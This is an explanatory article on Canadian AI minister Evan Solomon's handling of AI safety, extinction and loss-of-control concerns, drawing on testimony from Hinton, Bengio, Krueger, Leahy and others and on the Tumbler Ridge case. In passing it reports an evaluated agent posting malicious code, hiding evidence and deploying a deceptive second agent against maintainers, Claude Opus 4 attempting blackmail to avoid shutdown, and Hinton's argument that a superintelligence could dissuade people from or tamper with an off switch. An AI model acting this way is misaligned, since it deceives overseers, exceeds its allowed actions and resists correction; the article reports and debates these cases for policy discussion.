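# Evan Solomon on AI safety, catastrophic risk and existential risk

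## Solomon's office and the warnings he is asked about

Evan Solomon is a former journalist who became Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025. He spent more than two decades in broadcasting and hosted the political programmes *Power & Politics* on the CBC and *Power Play* and *Question Period* on CTV, according to the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025). Before he entered politics he lived in New York and was publisher of GZERO Media, the media arm of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. In Maclean's' *Evan Solomon Is the Opposite of an AI Doomer* he recalled that Mark Carney called him after Justin Trudeau stepped down and asked him to run. The House of Commons' *Roles* page dates his election as Liberal MP for Toronto Centre to 28 April 2025 and his start as minister to 13 May, when he also took charge of the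 federal development agency for southern Ontario. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) shows that he still held the AI post on 3 November 2026.

Solomon covered AI before he became minister. In 2023 he joined Ian Bremmer, the founder of Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, for a GZERO special report on how to keep AI from becoming ungovernable. He revealed more of his own thinking the next year in a column about a Canadian opinion poll, where he compared AI to a Formula One car and regulation to a tricycle. He argued that governments can't keep up with the engineering, so they need the industry's help to write the rules, and the industry may then write them for its own benefit. He also saw a problem in the polling, because 70% of respondents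 wanted stronger regulation of technology companies but few people trust governments to do the regulating. The column doesn't mention extinction. Solomon hoped that governments that got AI right might win back public trust, and he later made trust central to his case as minister.

### A narrow office and a lapsed law

Solomon's title suggests more power than his job carries. In Toronto Life's *I was such a nerd*, the interviewer described his work as digitizing government and encouraging companies to adopt AI, which Solomon called "partly right". In *Solomon's Choice*, the law professor Michael Geist listed the other departments with a claim on AI in May 2025: Industry, which had handled AI policy until then; Canadian Heritage, which had a large say over copyright; and Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board. He expected AI to become a "shared responsibility", with long delays while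 officials sought consensus.

Because of that division, Solomon can often answer for only part of the government's response to the dangers people ask him about, such as deepfakes or an AI-run cyberattack. Criminal law belongs to the Minister of Justice, and cybersecurity is mainly a matter for Public Safety. Responsibility for online harms has moved back and forth between Canadian Heritage and Justice, which sponsored the previous government's Online Harms Act. When Solomon took office, no minister had a statute that dealt with training dangerous AI models.

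Canada had no general AI law when Solomon took office. The closest it had come was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which lapsed four months earlier, in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session. The Trudeau government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, together with a new private-sector privacy law. AIDA would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output, monitor the systems, and notify the minister when serious harm was likely. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

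How much Canada lost is debatable. Geist thought the bill was ill-considered and out of step with the rest of the world, since it largely copied the European Union's approach just as other countries were turning away from it. The bill was also poorly suited to the largest dangers. AIDA's first draft defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, and although the government later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, the act mainly addressed products that treat people badly. Solomon told Maclean's that he got up to speed on Bill C-27 by uploading it to Google's NotebookLM, having the software turn it into a podcast, and listening on the 15-minute drive to his constituency office.

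### What the words mean

An existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any very large-scale harm, such as harm from cyberattacks or weapons. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Some of the people who warn about it use a stronger definition. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety firm Conjecture, told MPs that a superintelligent system is also one that can act beyond human oversight and control, which makes the ability to escape control part of the definition. The first definition leaves open whether people could control such a system, and most of the dispute is about that question.

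The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. It arises because engineers write code that tells a neural network how to learn, and the network picks up its behaviour from huge amounts of data, so developers can't fix bad behaviour by changing a line of code. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most of modern AI, compared the control developers have to a parent's control over a child. Developers often try to fix the problem by having people rate a model's answers and training the model towards higher ratings. But Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that a system may give answers people like without pursuing the goals its makers intended.

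*‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports an example from the same event. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, described a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its challenge. When the human maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence and set up a second agent, posing as a user, to persuade them that the request was reasonable. The agent was still pursuing its assigned task rather than ambitions of its own, but the case shows that a system can use deception without being asked to.

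Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. When his One Decision hosts asked about switching such a system off, Hinton called the question sensible and gave two reasons why that may not work. A system much cleverer than the people in charge of the switch could talk them out of using it, and it might be able to interfere with the switch.

### The extinction statement, and Hinton and Bengio since

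In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name came first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also signed. Fortune (2023) described the statement as a call for urgent regulation, but it contained no specific measures. This may be why people who were building the systems felt able to sign it.

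Hinton, who holds a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, did his pioneering work on neural networks at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013. He left in 2023 to warn about the technology, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts. Solomon likes to cite Hinton as one of Canada's strengths in AI. When Maclean's asked him how AI could secure Canada's sovereignty, he began by saying that two of the three "godfathers of AI", Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are in the country.

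Hinton's core argument is about goals. A system given the goal of travelling from Britain to North America, he told One Decision in July 2025, will work out for itself that it needs to get to an airport. Capable systems set themselves such sub-goals all the time, and nobody can list them in advance. A system with superhuman intelligence could wipe people out if it came to see them as an obstacle, perhaps just by talking others into doing the work. Hinton doesn't think developers can remove that ability, so he focuses on whether the system would want to use it. He compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who needs to be sure that it won't want to kill when it grows up. Nobody knows how to be sure of this with AI. In August 2025 he proposed that companies engineer "maternal instincts" into their models, so that they care for people instead of accumulating power over them. Fortune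 (2026) lists this idea among his recurring themes.

By the autumn of 2026, Hinton's tone was more urgent. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he said humanity had only a couple of years to adapt. He put the odds that AI will exterminate people within a few decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed this figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

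Huang has a point about the number, which is a personal judgment with no record of past cases behind it. Hinton himself says that nobody knows how to think about what will happen. But the argument would hold at a much lower figure, because most people would stay off the bus at 1% too. The comparison is weaker on benefits, because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas Hinton expects AI to do wonderful things for healthcare and education. That is why he said in 2025 that there was no chance of stopping its development. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, counts him among those who want to slow it down quickly, which is consistent with thinking it can't be stopped. He told her that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity and that far too little effort was going into preventing it.

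Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, reaches a similar conclusion but relies less on a number. Taylor Owen, who interviewed him for the podcast *Machines Like Us*, summarized his earlier position in GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* as the view that even a small chance of AI threatening humanity's existence is reason to proceed with tremendous caution. In a July 2026 conversation for GZERO Media, Bengio focused more on institutions, arguing that AI is developing faster than the bodies responsible for overseeing it and that the major AI powers will have to cooperate. The conversation also covered whether traditional safety testing is still enough, an awkward question for any government that relies on a testing institute, as Canada does. Bengio's own technical answer is LawZero, a non-profit trying to build an AI system that is safe by design. In October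 2026, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models able to hack and would record containment failures.

### What the ethics committee heard

The House of Commons ethics committee began studying AI and its regulation in September 2025, and heard some of the starkest versions of this case before Solomon appeared there. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal who says he initiated the 2023 statement, gave the most careful version in early 2026.

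Krueger argued that none of the safeguards developers might rely on is adequate. He said that thousands of research papers in a decade have not explained how even existing systems work, which leaves developers unable to control them through understanding. Current tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe. Researchers know only approximately how to instil the right values in a system, he said, and a small error could lead a superintelligent one to take the resources people need to survive. Even if companies kept control at first, he argued, AI would replace people throughout society and political power would pass to systems that decide too quickly for humans to take part, leading more slowly to the same end. He thought superintelligence was about five years away and wanted an international slowdown or pause, if necessary by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the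 few factories that make them.

His account of present methods is strong, but his forecast that no amount of investment will solve these problems in the foreseeable future is a judgment about research that hasn't happened yet. He and Hinton agree about the danger, but they would spend the next few years quite differently, because Hinton regards research into making AI benevolent as the only hope.

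Leahy had testified with his colleague Gabriel Alfour on 1 December 2025 before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). He was particularly worried that companies are racing to automate AI research, because once a system is good enough to build better systems, it might already be too late to intervene. He asked Canada to recognize superintelligence publicly as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent its development on Canadian soil. He cited as a precedent the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which Cold War rivals agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both men were campaigners as well as experts, with ties to ControlAI, a group that lobbies on these risks.

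MPs pressed them on what would happen if Canada held back and Russia or China didn't. Alfour replied that whoever builds a superintelligent system loses, because no country could control it (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He conceded that before that point there is a real race, and that whoever builds the stronger systems benefits. This makes his position harder to defend, because a government that isn't already convinced that control is impossible still has reason to keep racing, and it may not know when it has built a superintelligent system. Leahy said that people probably wouldn't recognize the first one until it was too late.

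At that meeting, Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, complained that Solomon did not want to meet the committee and had said in June that he would put economic benefits ahead of regulation. Leahy said he knew Canada less well than Britain, but answered that focusing on the positives is "more profitable and more fun". He said nuclear power became useful and safe because of decades of safety engineering and good regulation.

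Krueger's fellow witnesses, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, proposed something closer to ordinary regulation. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Aguirre asked for a ban on superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and the public accepts it, and for support for AI tools with a limited purpose, such as detecting cancer. Tegmark complained that Canada regulates sandwiches more than AI, and wanted companies to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug makers must. He thought one such law would cover both chatbots that harm children and systems that could escape control, so a minister would not have to choose between present and future harms.

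### Rich Sutton's dissent

Solomon has relied on a different Canadian authority, Rich Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error. Sutton doesn't dispute that superintelligence is coming. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that some succession from humans to digital intelligence, or to augmented humans, is inevitable. He said that no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can call a halt. He also said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

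Sutton disagrees with Hinton about how to feel about this. He says people can regard such systems as their offspring and take pride in them, or regard them as alien and be horrified, and he sees no need for the horror. He is also suspicious of demands for central control over AI, which he likens to demands for central control over people. His view has some force as an argument against panic or a global ban, but it is much less useful to a minister who wants to tell the public that humans will stay in charge, because Sutton doesn't expect them to.

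## His case for putting trust, privacy and practical harms first

Solomon's own argument starts with the low use of AI among Canadian companies rather than with extinction. He says that Canada has the best AI research in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but ranks near the bottom for using AI. Toronto Life's *Minister of AI Evan Solomon says Canada can't let Silicon Valley decide* cites a figure from the federal AI strategy: only about 12% of the country's businesses reported using AI to make their products or provide their services in the year to mid-2025. He argues that people won't adopt what they don't trust, so the government has to protect their data, their children and their jobs. In April 2026 he repeated to senators his line that "adoption moves at the speed of trust", as recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

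Surveys support part of this. Lunau (2026), in *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, cites a 2024 poll in which 31% of Canadians said they trusted AI, 19 points below the global average, and a 2025 poll in which 85% wanted the government to regulate it. But those polls surveyed the public, while the 12% figure counts businesses. A business may hold back simply because it sees no return, so more trust might increase adoption less than Solomon hopes. In a KPMG survey, only 2% of Canadian business leaders reported a return on their investment in generative AI. The Dais, a Toronto research institute, found no link between adopting AI and short-term productivity gains in Canadian firms, although its data came from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

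His argument also affects which dangers get attention. If the aim is adoption, the most important harms are those that put people off using AI, such as a leaked health record or a fake nude image, and extinction seems remote by comparison. But Toronto Life also cites a federal study in which half of Canadians viewed AI as a threat to humanity, and Lunau suggests that Hinton's and Bengio's warnings may help explain the country's pessimism. If she is right, a minister who wants public trust has a reason to address extinction directly, however likely he thinks it is.

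### The June 2025 speech and "light, tight, right"

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025 in Ottawa, at an event organized by the think tank Canada 2020. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that he promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (giving them too much weight) so that the economy could benefit from AI. Comparing AI innovation to a "bucking bronco", he said regulation was about making sure "the horse doesn't kick people in the face" rather than finding a saddle for it, and that he would start with data protection and privacy. Shankar, in *Canada’s new AI minister says he won’t ‘over-index’ on AI regulation*, quotes him as adding that Canada's fight was "not to scare people".

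Much of his case rested on what other countries would do. He said the United States and China had no desire to accept any constraint, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. When asked about regulating AI given signs that some systems try to preserve themselves, he replied that "no constraint has worked" and mentioned Canada's voluntary code of conduct, according to Lunau.

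This reasoning works better for some rules than for others. Canada can't stop a company in California from training a model, but it can set conditions for any company that handles Canadians' data, whatever Washington does, so privacy is a sensible place for a Canadian minister to start. Canada has less power over the larger dangers, but that doesn't make them smaller.

Solomon didn't rule out further legislation. He said the previous government's privacy and AI bill was "not gone" and that regulation would come in steps. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that later that week, at a technology conference in Paris, he said he feared "unconstrained development without any ethics and values". His biggest fear, he said, was that every country would try to act alone.

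He soon had a slogan for his approach, "light, tight, right". BetaKit's *“Light, tight, right” regulation* links it to his talk to chief executives at a Creative Destruction Lab event that summer. The reasoning, according to Lunau, is that too much regulation can drive companies and capital away. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, describes a "middle path" between the European Union's strict AI Act and the hands-off American approach, and quotes Solomon as saying that Canada can't "have the Wild West" either. The slogan covers how heavy the rules should be but not which systems they should apply to, so almost any bill could fit it.

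### What he counts as a harm

In Solomon's first months in office, Toronto Life asked him whether he considered AI a threat. He answered that it raises "important concerns relating to privacy, safety and job loss", then turned to the roughly 150,000 Canadians who already work in the field. He didn't explain what "safety" covered. He was wary of legislating on deepfakes because he thought people always find ways around laws. He said that nobody would close every stairwell in an apartment building after an assault in one of them, and that "hard cases make bad laws". He thought the previous government had spent too long looking for a perfect regulatory structure, but admitted that Canada had "no life jacket yet".

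Maclean's headlined its interview with Solomon by calling him the opposite of an AI doomer, a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. Solomon doesn't use the word or discuss extinction in the published interview. He said that "AI is just a tool", like an electric saw that spares a carpenter some work, and recalled that his father had once distrusted bank machines. He accepted that better tools have unanticipated consequences, since a club used to kill a bear may later be used to kill a neighbour.

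Solomon's comparison of AI to a club fits misuse, which includes scams, deepfakes and many cyberattacks. It doesn't answer Hinton's argument, because it works only if a person always decides what the tool is for. Hinton worries about systems that set their own sub-goals, and a club has no goals. The agent that deceived software maintainers on GitHub was already doing something that no club or saw can do.

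His list was longer but similar in kind when he made an opening statement to the Senate on 14 April 2026. He began with a Halifax cardiologist whose AI tool picks out the most urgent heart murmurs in newborns and might cut the wait for a specialist from 17 months to one. He then named "real concerns about privacy, jobs and the health of our democracy", and promised to act on deepfakes and online manipulation and to protect children and vulnerable communities. He said that the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI, would help the government understand "the risks", without specifying them. He didn't mention extinction or loss of control. He had only five minutes, so the omission is evidence of his priorities but not that he disbelieves in those risks. The first senator to question him began by asking about Claude Mythos, an AI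 model that finds weaknesses in computer systems.

Jobs are the weakest part of his case. When a senator told him that employment was growing much more slowly among young Canadians than among older ones, he said he was deeply concerned, but that AI adoption, at only 12%, was too low to have large effects on employment. At a Toronto Life event after the release of the June 2026 strategy, the moderator brought up Hinton's existential warnings and then young people's trouble finding a first job. Solomon interrupted to ask for evidence about the jobs, and cited the Bank of Canada's view that there is little sign of widespread losses. He may be right about the data so far, but if low adoption has kept job losses down, his main policy of raising adoption would bring more of them. He concedes that AI could eventually displace some workers, and his answer is training and education.

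### Ron Deibert's objection

Ron Deibert, who founded the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab to investigate digital threats to human rights and democracy, thinks Solomon underrates the harms AI is already doing. In a Globe and Mail article summarized in Citizen Lab's *Canada’s New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025), he argued that AI's efficiency may be what makes it harmful. Psychological operations and cybercrimes that used to take a lot of time and money have become cheap, and poorly regulated startups sell ideological manipulation on an industrial scale. Deibert wanted the minister to reduce these risks "rather than naively championing the tech behind it all".

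This criticism is harder for Solomon to deflect than a warning about superintelligence, because Deibert also puts present harms first but doesn't think Solomon was doing much about them. When the article appeared in September 2025, Solomon's privacy bill was still nine months away.

Deibert refused to take part in the 30-day consultation on AI strategy that Solomon launched that month, telling Lunau he didn't want to "lend credibility" to a flawed process. He and more than 120 other groups and individuals also signed an open letter in which they complained that the survey questions favoured business and that the 28-member task force lacked civil liberties groups. He wanted privacy reform, and he wanted the law to require transparency from AI companies and independent audits of their platforms. The closest Solomon came to a reply was in October, when Lunau asked him about complaints that the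 task force wasn't inclusive enough and the timetable was too short. Solomon said he was "pretty satisfied" with the mix, and asked whether the findings of a year-long task force would still be relevant when it finished. That is a reasonable defence of the timetable, but it doesn't address Deibert's demand for audits.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then apparently killed herself. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Global News' *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Later that month it emerged that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months before the attack and hadn't told the police.

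O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company had handled the shooter's account in a letter to Solomon on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account, but didn't see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. The Wall Street Journal reported that her messages referred to gun violence, but BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* notes that OpenAI didn't share them with the public or the Canadian government.

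Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa for a meeting with him and other ministers on 24 February. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* that he told reporters the next morning, "Of course a failure occurred here," and said he was disappointed that the company had brought no concrete proposals. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI didn't do so quickly. In her letter a day later, O'Leary wrote that under new criteria OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

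Solomon still wanted "a detailed plan", Global News reported, and he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a video call on 4 March. He asked the company to review cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Solomon said Altman agreed, but an OpenAI spokesperson didn't specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI would also consider bringing Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into its reviews, and report on how it identifies high-risk users. Solomon planned to have CAISI examine that report. He also told Altman that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved an apology.

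Solomon moved quickly for a minister with no statute to enforce, but he obtained only promises. In the Senate that April, Senator Arnot asked whether Canada would continue to let organizations define their own standards. Solomon said that "we will not rely simply on self-regulation" and that he would respond once he had CAISI's assessment. In his next answer, he cited a voluntary code that 48 organizations had signed. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that Parliament had never said what AI companies must do when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour.

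Filling that gap would improve safety at the expense of privacy, though Solomon treats both as sources of trust. Geist told BetaKit that a lower, mandatory threshold for reporting chats to the police could harm privacy, and that few people would want Google to monitor and report on their emails. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive. She has a point about the product, but a reporting duty would still lead companies to read more private conversations. Solomon told reporters in February that the shooting had changed "the urgency" but not the government's approach to regulation, and he saw no conflict with "light, tight, right".

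### The privacy bill and its regulator

Solomon sounded friendlier to regulation by the summer of 2026. At the Toronto Life event, the magazine's editor asked how Canada could regulate AI companies without driving them abroad. Solomon pointed to medicines and commercial aviation, where clear rules have built public trust. "When you have FDA approval of a drug, it creates value," he said, referring to the American drug regulator. "Regulation creates value." Max Tegmark had made the same comparison to the ethics committee when he argued that companies should have to prove their AI is safe before selling it, a requirement Solomon didn't propose.

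On 15 June 2026, Solomon tabled Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The Government of Canada (2026) said the act would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, set higher standards for children's information and let people ask companies to delete their data. Companies would also have to be open about their use of automated systems in significant decisions about individuals. The bill largely matches what Solomon told the Senate in April, when he said he was looking at all of these measures except recognizing privacy as a fundamental right.

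According to the law firm Fasken's analysis, *Bill C-36* (2026), the bill would also let people put their case to an employee who could review an automated decision. It would widen the exceptions to consent, including for training AI models on publicly accessible information. Unlike the bill that contained AIDA, it has no separate AI law. The government's chatbot rules are in another bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which Culture Minister Marc Miller is responsible for.

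A single new regulator would enforce both. Its official name under C-36 would be the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, though news reports and Solomon's critics have used several names for it, most often the Canadian Digital Safety Commission. It would take over responsibility for private-sector privacy from the existing privacy commissioner, and cabinet would appoint its five full-time members.

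Solomon told a Montreal conference in September 2026 that this regulator could hold abusive technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines". BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026) set the claim beside a ceiling of $10 million or 3% of global revenue. Under C-36 the limit is whichever of those is greater, and for the most serious offences it rises to $25 million or 5%. The arithmetic looks like this:

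| Company's global revenue | Maximum at 3% | Maximum at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | $500 million |
| $20 billion | $600 million | $1 billion |
| $33.3 billion | $1 billion | $1.67 billion |
| $66.7 billion | $2 billion | $3.3 billion |

Solomon's claim could therefore be true for the very largest companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, but it describes the maximum penalty, not what a typical offender would pay. Fasken notes that the lapsed Bill C-27 had the same ceilings. The penalties in C-36 would apply to mishandling personal data, not to training a dangerous model.

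None of this is in force. C-36 was still at second reading in the House of Commons in late August 2026, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*. The bill also depends on C-34, which would create the commission, and MPs only began debating C-34 at second reading on 21 October. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, complained that C-34 leaves roughly 50 key decisions to cabinet and to a commission that doesn't exist yet. He expects the new privacy law to take effect only around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

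## His answers on superintelligence, loss of control and extinction

Within a month of taking office, Solomon was asked about AI systems that resist human control and try to preserve themselves. This was at the June 2025 event where he said that no constraint had worked. As an example of such behaviour, Lunau cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a company executive who was going to shut it off. Solomon replied, "How do you regulate?", but accepted that some guardrails were necessary, such as data and privacy protection. In Lunau's account, he didn't say whether a system that resists shutdown worried him.

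### The meeting with Hinton

Hinton had a chance to answer Solomon's question about two weeks later. Castaldo (2025) reported in *‘Potentially very dangerous’* on 26 June that Hinton was due to meet the minister that Thursday and would press him to regulate AI. Hinton thought most people had little idea of the risks. The risks he named included misinformation, job losses and advanced cyberattacks. He knew industry would push back and international agreements would be hard to reach, but still believed regulation was necessary.

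Neither man appears to have described the conversation in public, so it's unclear what Hinton asked for, how much they discussed extinction or what Solomon replied. Solomon's public position didn't change much. In the interview Toronto Life published that August, he listed his concerns as privacy, safety and job loss. The following February he told MPs that he had spoken to "them a lot", apparently meaning Hinton and Bengio, so the June meeting probably wasn't his only contact with Hinton.

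### Luc Thériault's questions

Solomon's most revealing exchange about superintelligence was a five-minute one on 5 February 2026, before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Earlier in the meeting, Thériault had welcomed him and remarked that it had taken ten requests to get him there.

Thériault distinguished specialized AI, which he called promising for medicine and economic growth, from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match or surpass people across most intellectual tasks. He said that even the makers of artificial general intelligence neither understand nor control it. He added that Nobel laureates and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were warning of risks to humanity, and asked what measures the minister would take to manage superintelligence.

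Solomon replied by describing Canada's three national AI institutes and their best-known scientists. He said Hinton was concerned, Bengio was part of the country's AI safety work, and Sutton had "a slightly different view". There was "not necessarily a lot of consensus", he said, but there were "real questions and concerns". He thought the government should be neither "cheerleaders or doomsayers" and should find a pragmatic way to use AI safely. He mentioned specific measures last, naming the AI safety institute and future legislation on privacy and data. Thériault then cut him off, so he may have had more to list, but he had spent most of his answer on what other people think. Three days earlier, he had named the same three scientists to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research purely as proof of Canadian talent.

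Thériault then asked about a large cyberattack the previous autumn, which he said AI had carried out without substantial human intervention. All of the government's strategies against cyberattacks predated the attack. Solomon cited Bill C-8, the public safety minister's cybersecurity bill, and a programme to keep four quantum computing companies in Canada. The bill is relevant, but the programme does little about AI agents that can break into networks today. Quantum computers are a separate threat because they may one day break the encryption that protects data.

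With his time almost gone, Thériault asked whether Solomon recommended pausing the development of generative and general AI, and whether he would work with other countries to keep superintelligence from overtaking humanity. The chair said he almost needed a one-word answer. Solomon said that the government had invested $50 million in the safety institute, that Bengio was "very aware" of the matter and that safety was "top of mind".

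Solomon didn't answer yes or no. The previous government had already set aside the $50 million in 2024. Seven months after the exchange, Mark Carney partly addressed Thériault's point about other countries by calling for an international Technology Stability Board. Solomon doesn't appear to have answered the question about a pause since then.

### How much the experts disagree

Thériault wouldn't accept that there was no consensus. He said experts might disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, but they agree there is a risk. He cited a letter that more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton and Bengio. This was probably the 2023 extinction statement, which a witness had quoted to the committee in December. He said the only dispute was whether humanity was playing Russian roulette with one, two or three bullets.

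Neither man had strong evidence about the field as a whole. Signatories are self-selected, so the 350 signatures show that many serious researchers are worried but not how many disagree. Solomon's sample was three famous Canadians, two of whom side with Thériault.

Sutton, the third, supports Solomon's position less than he seems to. BetaKit notes that he has called AI doomers "out of line" and takes a looser stance on regulation, and Castaldo contrasts his view with Bengio's on whether to regulate at all. But Sutton also expects AI to surpass people, and he disagrees with Hinton mainly about whether that would be bad. His forecast fits poorly with Solomon's opening statement that day that AI is meant to "serve people, not the other way around".

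Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a different objection on a panel with Solomon in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as saying that a 10% chance of extinction is "not a mathematical result" and that such figures mislead the public because people present a "gut vibe check" as a measurement. He wanted policy to start from existing technology and what can be foreseen in the near future.

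Gomez is right about the numbers, and his point also counts against Thériault's comparison. One bullet in a six-shot revolver means a chance of about 17%, two mean 33% and three mean 50%, so the comparison implies a minimum close to the top of Hinton's range. But if nobody can calculate the chance of extinction, nobody can show that it is negligible. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, because his company builds large language models and has received $240 million from the federal government.

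So Solomon was correct that experts disagree, and Thériault was wrong to limit the disagreement to timing and odds. Experts also disagree about whether the outcome would be bad and whether governments should try to prevent it. But this disagreement doesn't mean the government can put off deciding what to do. Thériault had asked for measures, and a government can prepare for a danger without knowing how likely it is. Solomon had given the same reply in 2025, when Maclean's asked how he would protect workers and he said there was "no consensus" that AI would displace large numbers of jobs.

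Three weeks after the exchange, on 26 February, Hinton told the Senate's Standing Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that most experts expect AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years, and that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". He thought that perhaps 1% of AI researchers were working on the problem, and suggested that the government try to force more research.

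He also answered Solomon's argument that Canada would be wasting its time by acting alone. If Europe and Canada banned chatbots that didn't meet their rules, he said, the United States might have to follow, because companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere. He wanted the law to make companies disclose the tests they had run and the results. Such a law would have less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own use, and a loss of control might begin with such a model.

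### Claude Mythos

Solomon was more forthcoming about dangers that already existed. A photograph in CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* shows him on a panel with Bengio at the Liberal Party convention in Montreal on 10 April 2026. Four days later Senator Carignan asked him about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic had instead set up a group called Glasswing so that cybersecurity companies could use the model to find their own vulnerabilities. Carignan asked whether Solomon had requested that Canada and its agencies join.

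Solomon told the Senate of Canada that his team had met Anthropic the night before and he had met its senior leaders that morning. He had also raised child protection and the company's process for escalating safety concerns with them. But he couldn't say whether Canada was included. When Carignan asked again whether Canadian agencies would get access as soon as possible, Solomon called it "the exact right question" and promised that Canadian institutions would have the capacity to protect themselves.

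Carignan's last question on the subject was whether Solomon had brought in the defence, public safety and finance ministers. Solomon said he was working closely with the defence minister and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which had published guidance for businesses that weekend. The Bank of Canada had met major lenders about the risk a few days earlier. He didn't mention the ministers of public safety or finance.

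On Mythos, Solomon could point to meetings and published guidance, but he had offered Thériault neither on superintelligence. This is partly because the Cyber Centre already existed to deal with cyberattacks, while no Canadian body had the power to stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. Even with Mythos, the most important safeguard was Anthropic's own decision to hold the model back. Solomon didn't say what Canada would do if the next company to build such a model released it.

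### Hinton's warning at the University Club

His prepared lines that summer were about opportunity. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), an 8 June note for Question Period, suggested he begin by saying that Canada was "seizing its AI moment". He doesn't appear to have given an answer about superintelligence in Question Period or in reply to a petition.

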